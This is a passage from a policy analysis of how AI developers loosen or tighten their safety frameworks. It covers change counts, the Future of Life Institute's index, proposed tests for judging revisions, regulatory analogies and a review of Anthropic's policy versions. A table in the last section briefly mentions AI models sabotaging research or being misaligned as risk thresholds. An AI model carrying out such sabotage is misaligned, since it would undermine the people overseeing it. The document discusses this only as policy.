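Even a developer acting in good faith may loosen more than it tightens, because it notices commitments that are too strict sooner than ones that are too lax. A commitment that is too strict delays launches and annoys staff until somebody looks into it, while one that is too lax causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

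Suppose the company has set ten commitments too strictly and ten too laxly. It notices and corrects eight of the strict ones and two of the lax ones. Eight of its ten changes are loosenings, and every one passes the evidence test. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but the company is left with two commitments that are too strict and eight that are too lax.

A tendency to loosen commitments more readily than tighten them doesn't show up in any single revision, which is the main reason to look at a developer's whole record. To correct it, a developer has to go looking for commitments that are too lax. It could, for example, pay outsiders to describe a disaster that its framework would have allowed.

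### What the counts show

In the study of silent changes, Zhu also recorded the direction of each change. Across the twelve pairs of consecutive versions in the full comparison, developers made material changes to 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (75 percent) and strengthened the rest. They also added 173 new commitments.

| Developer | Revisions traced | Commitments loosened | Commitments tightened | Commitments added |
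|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

(The rows add up to 307 changed commitments, one more than the total Zhu gives.)

Loosenings outnumbered tightenings in nine of the twelve pairs. The exceptions were Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's 2026 revision, and a small xAI revision with one loosening and three tightenings. No single developer accounts for the overall result, since leaving out each one in turn gives a share between 67 and 78 percent.

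Part of the imbalance comes from 54 mixed changes (stricter in one respect, looser in another), which Zhu counts as loosenings. Excluding them lowers the share of loosenings to 70 percent, and counting them all as tightenings lowers it to about 58 percent.

If each pair were equally likely to lean either way, nine or more of the twelve would lean toward loosening about 7 percent of the time (299 of 4,096 possible outcomes). This calculation proves little, because the pairs aren't independent. They come from only seven developers, which face similar laws and can read one another's frameworks. One pair, two xAI drafts dated ten days apart, contains a single change. An honest developer may also loosen more often than it tightens, for the reasons already given or because its first version was too strict.

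### Did developers start out too strict?

Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's original policy was always a "v1" to improve on. He objects to the way many people treat any less binding revision as inherently dishonorable. Some critics of the 2026 rewrite agree that the old policy was badly designed. One of them, Oliver Habryka, called the policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

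A developer that starts with a safety margin should expect to loosen later. Suppose the company's best guess is that models start to help novices at 75 points, give or take 15 (one standard deviation), so it sets the threshold 15 points lower, at 60. A good trial then cuts the uncertainty to 5 points, and a margin of 5 is now enough. The trial could move the best guess in either direction, typically by about 14 points, but the smaller margin raises the threshold by 10. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the new threshold will be higher than the old one about 76 percent of the time. An honest and cautious company would then loosen about as often as the developers in Zhu's study did, although the match is a coincidence.

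If shrinking margins explain the loosenings, they should come with evidence that reduced the uncertainty, and they should become less common in later revisions. Google DeepMind's record fits the second prediction, since its share of loosenings fell from 74 percent in one revision to 38 percent in the next. Anthropic's share rose from 82 percent in its first revision to 93 percent in February 2026, and xAI's has no steady trend. These comparisons are rough because successive revisions changed different commitments.

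Developers also had plenty of room to tighten. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting every leading practice that a peer already uses would score 51 percent on their criteria, almost three times the median. The score doesn't measure whether a particular threshold is too low or too high.

A company can also start out too strict for a less innocent reason. It can win praise and trust for a demanding promise that it has little prospect of keeping, then loosen the promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. Loosening it may even be the right decision, but Mowshowitz argues that the company should still answer for making a promise it was always going to break.

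### Do new commitments make up for the loosening?

The 75 percent figure leaves out the 173 new commitments. If each of them counts as a tightening, loosenings make up 48 percent of all changes, and the imbalance disappears.

That calculation is too favorable to developers. Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of the additions, and without Meta the share of loosenings rises to 55 percent. Zhu probably overcounted Naver's additions, because the company's 2024 version exists in English only as a summary page. Zhu also counts promises that say only what a developer "may" do, so a developer can add several without obliging itself to do anything. Other additions may only restate what the law now requires, and Zhu doesn't separate these from voluntary ones.

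But some additions matter a lot, such as the reporting duties that made Williams and Freund more positive about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow. They also worry that other developers will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable. Counting changes can't settle whether the new reporting duties make up for the lost pause commitment, because that depends on how much each is worth.

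The count gives every material change the same weight. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause training until its security caught up with a model's capabilities counted as one loosening, and so did Google DeepMind's change from saying it would update its safety cases to saying it "may" do so.

The earlier filter example shows how misleading this can be. Loosening the filter raised the expected number of catastrophes by 0.009 a year when no rival offered the same help. Suppose the company also makes nine small tightenings, each of which lowers the expected number by 0.0001 a year. Ninety percent of its changes are tightenings, but it has added ten times as much risk as it has removed.

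### The review that NPR reported

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a story carried by NPR stations in July 2026, reports that a third-party review found leading AI companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The review was the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

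The institute gathered public evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and survey answers from five of them, and sorted it all into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Each decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results. No company scored above a C+ overall. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C− for their safety frameworks.

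The institute reports that these four companies have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own when their models approach danger thresholds, and that some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the whole panel thinks such changes have undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The Index's summary also attributes this view to "reviewers", but its detailed findings attribute it to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. The specific criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also come from a single reviewer.

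WBUR's word "quietly" is also misleading in at least two cases. Anthropic argued at length for dropping its pause commitment, and OpenAI listed its clause about careless rivals in its changelog.

The Index is best read as informed opinion about a few important changes. The experts graded companies against absolute standards and didn't count how many commitments each company had tightened and how many it had loosened. The institute also has a position on pausing, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

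Even so, the experts considered how important the changes were, which Zhu's count leaves out. By count, Meta looks like the best of the seven, since it tightened slightly more commitments than it loosened and added 57 others. The Index credits Meta with describing its threat modeling in more detail, but the reviewer still accused the company of backsliding because it had weakened its commitment to pause. The Index similarly praises Google DeepMind for extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of its models, but recommends that it reverse its backsliding on pauses.

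The four companies' changes to their pause commitments shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence. If each company loosened its pledge partly because the others had no firm one, they shared that reason.

### Why costly tightening is better evidence

Many tightenings require nothing of a developer that it wouldn't do anyway. A developer that already tests its models every month can promise to test them every six months. It can lower a threshold that none of its models will approach for years, or announce as a new commitment something that the law will require next month. A developer that wanted only to look balanced would choose changes like these.

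The same problem comes up between governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to overpower them. One of the two mechanisms it discusses is costly signals, which are actions that can reveal what someone intends because a person with different intentions would lose too much by taking them.

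Suppose that 90 percent of developers that revise their commitments honestly, and 85 percent of those that revise them with bias, would add a commitment that requires no sacrifice. A reader who was 50 percent confident that a developer was honest should become only 51 percent confident after seeing it add one. Now suppose the developer instead tightens a commitment by lowering a threshold, which delays its next launch by two months. If 30 percent of honest developers but only 5 percent of biased ones would do this, the same reader should go from 50 to 86 percent confident.

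The burden can also be lost customers, extra staff, or an outside tester with the power to embarrass the company. A developer can also show that it is willing to accept burdens by applying an existing rule strictly. Anthropic did this when it put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections before establishing that the model needed them, and OpenAI did it when it said in September 2026 that Astra required stronger safeguards. These decisions are evidence of good faith, but they didn't correct any commitments that were too lax.

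An expensive change doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. A developer could delay a launch for a useless test, or adopt an expensive rule because it hopes governments will impose it on poorer rivals. An expensive tightening is good evidence only if the developer can say what it learned and how the stricter rule will help.

Outsiders should avoid punishing loosening so heavily that developers stop making demanding promises. A company could publish a very lax framework, tighten it slightly each year, and still have weaker commitments than a company that started strict and loosened twice. Readers therefore need to consider how strict a framework is as well as whether it has been tightened or loosened.

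### What an outsider can check

Anyone with the old and new texts can count the changes and judge whether most of them tighten or loosen a commitment. This appears easier than deciding whether the developer announced them. Two additional Claude models coded a sample of Zhu's entries, and their agreement with Zhu was 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment, compared with about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change. Mixed changes can still be hard to classify.

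Deciding how much each change matters takes judgment. Outsiders can make their judgments easier to challenge by choosing a short list of important commitments before they read the new version. The list might include the thresholds, what happens when a model crosses one, outside testing, and protection against theft. If they choose it afterwards, they can favor whichever changes support a conclusion they already hold.

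A developer meets the two-way test if it has tightened at least one important commitment in response to evidence, at some disadvantage to itself and without a law requiring it. It partly meets the test if the changes it made to tighten its commitments were minor, put it at little disadvantage or were legally required. It does not meet the test if, over several revisions, it has loosened its important commitments and tightened none of them. A single revision is usually too little evidence to judge by. Five of the twelve developers in Zhu's study had never revised their frameworks, so the verdict for them is "impossible to check from outside".

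## Should loosening need stronger proof than tightening?

A developer with a good record of tightening can still loosen an important commitment on thin evidence. It passes the burden test if it demanded stronger proof for loosening that commitment than it would have for tightening it. Suppose the invented company lowers its virology threshold from 60 to 45 after one worrying trial. Under the burden test, one reassuring trial of equal quality would not be enough to raise the threshold to 75.

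### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Nobody appears to have spelled out this test for AI frameworks, and no developer appears to have adopted it. Critics of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came close when they objected that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can change it at any time. One critic has also argued for a norm against substantially weakening a policy, because the world may not have time to respond to a last-minute change, but that argument is more about notice than proof. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals sets conditions for loosening, but only when a rival's conduct is the reason.

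Anthropic came closest to requiring stronger proof for loosening than for tightening in the first version of its policy, in 2023. It expected most updates to be incremental, but could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would present the "compelling case" publicly as far as possible. It set no such conditions for tightening. However, the passage doesn't rule out a substantial loosening in calmer times, and the footnote about rivals in versions 2.1 and 2.2 required neither an extreme emergency nor consultation with a government.

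The 2023 policy also favored caution when a model crossed a test threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could replace the test as overly conservative only after confirming that the model was not close to the next level of risk, and it had to update the policy before resuming training. According to a footnote, better defenses against attacks or wider availability of the dangerous information might justify moving a model down a safety level. The footnote excluded the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom.

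### Weighing the two mistakes

The main argument for a higher bar is that wrongly loosening a commitment can be much worse than wrongly keeping it. Let *p* be the probability that loosening is safe, L the harm if the company loosens the commitment and is wrong, and K the waste if it keeps a commitment that it could safely have loosened. K includes staff time, delayed launches and blocked researchers.

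The expected cost of loosening is (1 − *p*) × L, and the expected cost of keeping the commitment is *p* × K. Loosening is better when the first is smaller, which works out to:

*p* > L ÷ (L + K)

If L is ten times K, the company should loosen only when it is more than 91 percent confident that doing so is safe (10 ÷ 11). If L equals K, anything above 50 percent is enough. By the same reasoning, the company should tighten when the probability that its present rule is unsafe exceeds K ÷ (L + K).

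| Harm from wrongly loosening | Confidence in safety needed to loosen | Probability of danger needed to tighten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to K | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × K | 67% | 33% |
| 10 × K | 91% | 9% |
| 100 × K | 99% | 1% |

If the invented company ran the pre-registered trial it could promise and got a null result, a reader's confidence that the threshold is too strict would rise from 30 to 67 percent. That is enough to loosen if the two mistakes are equally bad. If L is ten times K, the company would need three independent trials with that result, because two would raise the reader's confidence to only 90.6 percent, just below the level needed to loosen.

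Tightening needs much weaker evidence. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the threshold is too lax. Evidence that is twice as likely if the threshold is too lax as if it isn't would raise this to 9.5 percent, which is just enough to justify tightening.

Nobody has measured L or K for a real commitment, but the bar rises only from 83 to 95 percent as L goes from five to twenty times K. A bigger problem is that the bar approaches certainty when L is a catastrophe. More trials may not provide that certainty, because they can share a flaw, such as participants who are less determined than real terrorists.

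A wrong decision is also worse if the company can't reverse it. The company can restore a weakened filter within days of discovering a problem, but it can't recall stolen weights, so loosening protection against theft should need stronger proof.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the commitment already existing, so a company writing its first framework should weigh the two mistakes in the same way. The burden test is therefore closer than it looks to Karnofsky's view that people should judge each change on its merits, since the merits favor caution when L is much larger than K. Holding a change to a stricter standard just because it is a change requires a further argument.

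### The developer's own interest

One argument for requiring stronger proof for loosening is that the developer gains from it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that companies write their own safety rules and judge themselves against them, while the pressure to weaken the rules grows with the commercial stakes. Gallagher doesn't think the people involved are negligent.

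Suppose wrongly loosening a commitment does ten times as much harm to society as wrongly keeping it, but the company bears only a tenth of the harm from loosening and all of the harm from keeping. The two mistakes then harm the company equally, so if it considered only its own losses, it would loosen when it was 50 percent confident that loosening was right, instead of 91 percent.

Self-interest can also distort a company's judgment of the evidence. Say a reader starts out 70 percent confident that a change is safe. A reviewer with no stake in the decision would approve 95 percent of safe changes and 10 percent of unsafe ones. The company's staff would approve the same share of safe changes but 40 percent of unsafe ones, because they want to launch. The reviewer's approval should raise the reader's confidence to 96 percent, but the staff's should raise it to only 85 percent. If the bar is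 91 percent, only the reviewer's approval is enough. A company can therefore make up for some missing evidence by getting an independent review.

Self-interest usually favors loosening, because more money depends on the launch. But it can also favor keeping a safeguard, since a team that spent a year building a filter may be slow to admit that the filter does nothing.

### People who relied on the promise

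Staff, customers and lawmakers rely on a commitment when they make decisions. After the 2026 rewrite, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the old commitments as firmer than they were. In an exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Ó hÉigeartaigh said they had used this impression to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation.

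Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy "definitely played some role" in recruitment. Thomas also conceded that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment. But Thomas disputed the point about regulation, saying the intention had been to make if-then rules easier to write into law.

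If people relied on a commitment, breaking it does some harm, R, even when the replacement is just as safe. An employee can resign but can't recover the years spent at the company, and lawmakers who held off on passing a law may not get another chance. Because loosening causes R whether or not the replacement is as safe, the bar rises to (L + R) ÷ (L + K). If R is half of K, the bar goes from 91 to 95 percent when L is ten times K, and from 50 to 75 percent when L equals K.

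If R were as large as K, no amount of proof would justify loosening, and few people would accept that. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke important promises, writes that essentially nobody wants it to keep a commitment purely because it made one, if that means a pause that makes no sense. A developer can reduce R by giving early notice and by correcting employees who overstate how binding a commitment is.

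How far people could reasonably rely on a commitment depends on what the developer told them about future changes. Anthropic said at launch that its 2023 policy "will evolve over time", so nobody could count on the details staying the same. But it also told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and they could reasonably have relied on that.

Reliance can also count against tightening. A customer that built a product around a permissive model loses something when the developer restricts it.

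### What the law requires in other industries

Some laws already make it harder to loosen safeguards than to tighten them. Owners of US nuclear plants must run quality-assurance programs, covering such matters as audits, training and who reports to whom. Under section 50.54(a) of the federal nuclear regulations (10 CFR), an owner can change its program without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the agency has accepted. The NRC must first approve any change that does reduce them. The agency adopted this control in 1983, after some plants had changed their programs so much that they no longer met its regulations, according to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999). The NRC's newer framework for commercial reactors uses the same wording, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal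 regulations.

A similar rule covers the packaging and transport of radioactive material. Under the NRC's *Changes to quality assurance program*, a company needs the agency's approval before making a change that reduces its commitments. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must identify the change, give its reason, and explain why the revised program still satisfies the regulations. It doesn't have to show that the new program is as good as the old one. A company that had promised more than the legal minimum could therefore get approval to reduce its commitments to that minimum. AI developers have few specific legal minimums, so copying this rule would achieve little unless the company also had to compare the new safeguard with the old one.

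US drug-labeling rules treat strengthening and weakening a warning differently, in timing as well as proof. Under 21 CFR 314.70, the maker of a brand-name drug that has new information about a hazard can strengthen a warning as soon as it files the change with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which may still reject it later. To weaken or remove a warning, the maker must generally wait for approval. A related regulation requires a warning once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a harm, even without definite proof.

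Drug makers still need evidence to add a warning, because unnecessary warnings can frighten patients away from drugs that would help them. An AI developer following this model would lower a capability threshold at once and have the change reviewed afterwards, but would raise one only after review.

Section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act, which Congress added in 1987, is even closer to the burden test. It generally prevents regulators from loosening the limits in a factory's discharge permit when they renew it. One exception is for information that was unavailable when they issued the permit and would have justified a looser limit at the time. This is very close to the definition of recalibration. Revised regulations don't count as new information, so regulators can't use this exception to loosen a limit just because the policy changed.

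Another exception covers a factory that installed the required treatment equipment, ran it properly and still couldn't meet the limit. The regulator can then relax the limit, but only to the level the factory achieved, and never so far that the water would fail its quality standards. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for safeguards that prove too difficult. It would have to build the safeguard and show how well it worked before relaxing the standard. A forecast that the standard might be impossible to meet would not be enough.

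All of these laws depend on a regulator that can refuse a change. AI developers mostly approve their own changes, so a developer that wrote the same words into its framework would be promising to be strict with itself.

### Why a court refused to demand more

American courts don't generally apply a higher standard to a government agency just because it has changed its policy. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated isolated swear words on air and then decided that they could be indecent. An appeals court ruled that the FCC had to explain why its original reasons no longer held. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4, holding that an agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that these are better than its reasons for the old one.

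The FCC was tightening its policy, and the broadcasters wanted to keep the more lenient one. A presumption against all change can therefore protect lax rules as easily as strict ones. The burden test avoids this problem because it applies only to loosening.

The Court also said that an agency must give a more detailed justification when its new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. Both will often be true of a safety framework. A company that raises its threshold from 60 to 75 is contradicting its earlier judgment about where danger begins, and its staff may have taken their jobs because of the old rule. The Court ruled out changing a policy silently, and many AI developers' accounts of their changes would fail that requirement.

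In any case, *Fox* is a weak precedent for trusting companies. The Court was deciding how closely judges should examine an agency that Congress had assigned to make policy. Unlike the FCC, AI developers often earn more money when they relax a rule.

### Could a higher bar make safety worse?

The usual objection to the burden test is that it makes commitments easy to tighten but hard to loosen. A company that expects to be stuck with its promises may make fewer of them. Suppose the invented company is considering a promise to run an outside test that costs $1 million a year and has a 30 percent chance of proving useless. It values the trust it would gain from the promise at $1 million. If it could drop a useless test after one year, the expected waste would be $300,000, so the promise would be worth making. If proving the test useless took five years, the expected waste would be $1.5 million,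 and the company would not make the promise.

A ratchet also keeps bad rules in force, which takes up the time of staff who could be building something better. Anthropic makes a similar complaint about its old requirements. Diverting their time can reduce safety as well as waste money, so the loss belongs in K. If counting it raised K from a tenth of L to half of L, the bar for loosening would fall from 91 to 67 percent.

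The nuclear industry has had this problem for decades. In 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to relax its rule. According to the NRC's summary, the institute complained that plants and regulators argued at length over what counted as a "reduction in commitment", and that even less frequent audits with little effect on safety could need approval. The institute put the cost at more than $1 million a year for the whole industry, which is not much for about a hundred reactors. More worryingly, it said that plants sometimes gave up on improvements because approval took so much work.

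The institute wanted plants to ask permission only for changes that affected safety under the tests the NRC already used for equipment. The NRC refused because nobody could calculate how a change in training or management would affect the reliability of a pump. AI developers face the same difficulty with many procedural commitments. Readers can at least tell from the text whether a commitment has become weaker, even when nobody can measure the effect on safety.

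But the NRC agreed that its rule was too strict. It listed six kinds of change that plants could make on their own, some as minor as replacing specific job titles with general ones. Plants could also adopt a newer quality standard that the NRC had approved, or an alternative it had accepted elsewhere if the reasons for accepting it also applied to them. They could reorganize if the people checking quality stayed sufficiently independent of cost and schedule pressures.

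Allowing equivalent substitutes is the best answer to the ratchet objection, because it protects the level of safety without preserving every rule. It would let the invented company switch from its filter to identity checks, but somebody would still have to show that the two are equivalent. The NRC examined the substitutes before plants used them, and AI has no comparable list of approved safeguards. Until there is one, an outside laboratory could test both systems and publish the results.

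An expiry date can also make companies more willing to make promises. If the $1 million test ended automatically after two years, the expected waste would be $600,000, and the promise would again be worth making. Governments use expiry dates too. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* describes a December 2025 proposal to put conditional sunset dates on several obsolete nuclear regulations.

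An expiry date reverses the burden of proof, because the safeguard disappears unless someone argues for keeping it. A review date is therefore safer for important commitments. The company would have to publish its evidence by that date and decide whether to keep the commitment, which would stay in force until it did.

A high standard of proof can come under pressure. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, with an optional alternative set of quality-assurance criteria and more freedom for plants to make low-risk changes without approval. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The NRC attributes the changes to decades of experience, but it is also acting on a presidential order to revise its regulations wholesale. As with AI companies, it is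 hard to tell how much of the change comes from learning and how much from pressure.

### Does this conflict with willingness to tighten?

The burden test concerns how much proof a developer demands for a particular change, while the two-way test concerns its record over time. A developer can pass both by tightening on early warnings and loosening only on strong evidence. If it both tightens and loosens its commitments whenever a single study seems to call for it, it can pass the two-way test but fail the burden test.

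A cautious developer that follows the burden test may loosen more often than readers expect, because it can loosen as its safety margin shrinks without lowering the confidence it requires. If the company in the earlier margin example required 91 percent confidence throughout, a trial that left its best guess at 75 points would still let it raise the threshold from about 55 to about 68.

### What an outsider can check

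Outsiders can read a framework to see whether it sets a higher standard of proof for loosening, and they can compare the evidence behind different changes. Anthropic's precautionary protections for Claude Opus 4 show how a developer following the burden test should treat a warning. If Anthropic later removed them on evidence as uncertain as the evidence that led it to add them, it would fail the test.

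The timing of a review can also indicate whether a developer takes the burden of proof seriously. A developer that does would let stricter rules take effect at once and hold back looser ones until an independent reviewer had examined them. It would also explain loosened commitments more fully than tightened ones, but Zhu found that developers tend to do the opposite, on the stricter of the study's two measures.

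Outsiders usually can't see how confident the decision-makers were, or how they weighed the harm of loosening against the cost of keeping the rule.

A revision meets the burden test if the developer had already published a higher standard of proof for loosening than for tightening and shows that its evidence satisfies that standard. It partly meets the test if the developer had no such standard but published stronger evidence for this change than it had accepted for a comparable tightening. It does not meet the test if the published evidence was no stronger than for the tightening. If the developer publishes neither its standard nor enough evidence to compare, the verdict is "impossible to check from outside". That will be the usual verdict until developers write a standard for loosening into their frameworks.

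## Which of Anthropic's revisions would pass?

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times, more often than any other developer, and has usually explained the changes at some length. Outsiders therefore have more evidence for judging its revisions than those of any other company.

All eight revisions partly meet the review test, assuming that Anthropic followed its own procedure. Its board has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a revision, but nobody independent appears to have published a conclusion about any of the eight before it took effect.

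Anthropic provides redlines less consistently. Its policy page lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, although versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed the policy far more than the five revisions that have one.

### Version 2.0: general standards replace specific rules

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic named particular tests and controls in advance. In October 2024 it replaced many of them with general standards. Staff could now choose the tests for dangerous capabilities without the board's prior approval, provided they made a convincing case that a model was well short of each threshold. For ASL-3, Anthropic replaced detailed controls with a description of what they had to achieve. SaferAI, the group behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, called the new version a step backwards because it swapped precisely defined thresholds and safeguards for qualitative ones.

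Anthropic argued that specific methods go out of date, and that fixed tests can miss new dangers as well as exaggerate old ones. Part of the change was stricter, because the company now had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. This is why it later put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution.

When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted to four shortfalls under version 1.0. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed its test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, though one reading of the rules required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. And in one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that the policy called for.

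These admissions are embarrassing, and they count in Anthropic's favor. But in two of the four cases, the company then relaxed the rule it had failed to follow, by doubling the interval between assessments and dropping the buffer. Anthropic says the three extra days produced better evaluations, which is some evidence that the deadline was too tight but weak support for extending it by three months.

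Version 2.0 therefore partly meets the evidence test. It also partly meets the reasons test, because Anthropic gave reasons but said it was describing only "the most notable changes".

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: changes just before ASL-3 took effect

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programs and split its threshold for AI research in two. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance. The policy's changelog lists the dropped promise and gives a reason. But in the summary on its policy page, Anthropic calls the revision "minor updates" and mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards.

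Version 2.2 followed six weeks later and changed a single footnote about insiders who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic had previously promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) promises controls against only "basic insider risk", meaning risk from people who have no access, even temporary, to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has standing access to those systems, or can request temporary access, now counts as a "sophisticated" insider, however unskilled. The standard thus stopped covering the employees best placed to steal a model. The change took effect on May 14, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard.

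Anthropic explained that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said they would more likely get one through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question) than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This leaves out the possibility that a single employee posts the weights online, which would give everyone a copy. Anthropic acknowledges elsewhere in the same policy that people could probably bypass or remove a released model's safeguards easily.

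Karnofsky has since added a reason that Anthropic didn't give. He says some people believed the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. If that was the real reason, the change looks more like backsliding, because Anthropic could have kept the old standard by taking longer.

Version 2.2 passes the reasons test because Anthropic published a redline and an explanation. It fails the evidence test because the explanation rests on a judgment the company could have made at any time. It also fails the burden test, because Anthropic supported this loosening only with an argument, even though it published test results that same month to support its stricter treatment of Claude Opus 4.

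### What version 3.0 removed

Version 2.2 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards the company didn't yet have. Anthropic would look for a quicker measure that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also monitor new models in training, and pause training if one became as capable as the model it could not yet secure. Only the security standard could trigger this pause, so training could continue if the missing safeguards were those against misuse.

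By February 2026 the pause clause no longer constrained Anthropic much, because the company had put ASL-3 in place nine months earlier. The next level mattered more. Anthropic had promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold. It expected the next thresholds to require ASL-4, which it had never fully defined, and it would have to stop if it couldn't define and build ASL-4 in time.

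Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from what it thinks every developer should do. The thresholds in the two versions don't match exactly, so the comparison below is the closest available.

| What a model can do | What version 2.2 required | What Anthropic planned in version 3.0 | What it recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
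| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams develop such weapons | ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic expected to need but had not defined | Protections as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses, and advice to governments on detection and response | A strong argument that also covers well-resourced teams, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
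| Do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a case that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level | No direct equivalent; published reports on models with opportunities for serious sabotage | A strong argument that models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Dramatically accelerate AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work, and reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers even top-tier states and the developer's own insiders, probably with security near SL4 |

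In the second and fourth rows, Anthropic's own plan is clearly weaker than what the company thinks the danger requires. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, such as when the company is clearly in the lead.

Anthropic also dropped other commitments that received less attention. It had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, to prepare for having to pause training, and to run exercises to make sure it was ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to tell the board and the trust of their decision before going ahead with a model above a threshold. Under version 3.0, they tell the board and the trust promptly after approving a risk report. Anthropic mentions none of these changes in its announcement.

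Zhu's study found 86 material changes in this revision, of which 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Anthropic therefore clearly identified 28 changes and described another 31 too vaguely for readers to tell what had changed or in which direction. Under version 2.2, Anthropic was supposed to record any differences in a changelog, but in its two-sentence entry for version 3.0 it only called the revision a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the announcement. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, but the company could have published a table showing what had happened to each old commitment. The revision partly meets the reasons test.

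### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic argues that the old policy suffered from a combination of ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

The ambiguity matters because of the cautious default that Anthropic adopted in 2024. Suppose the invented company's tests can rule out danger only for models that score below 60, and can demonstrate it only for models above 90. If its best model improves by ten points a year, the company will have to treat its models as dangerous for three years without being able to convince anyone else that they are. This was tolerable at ASL-3, where Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place at reasonable cost. But if the next level required safeguards that the company couldn't build, it might have to pause for those three years while its competitors carried on.

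Anthropic calls this a collective-action problem because the total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. It repeated those words in July.

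Anthropic could have made its definition of ASL-4 easy to satisfy, but says it decided against this because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. That decision is evidence of good faith, because outsiders had no earlier definition to compare with a weak one and the company could probably have avoided most of the criticism.

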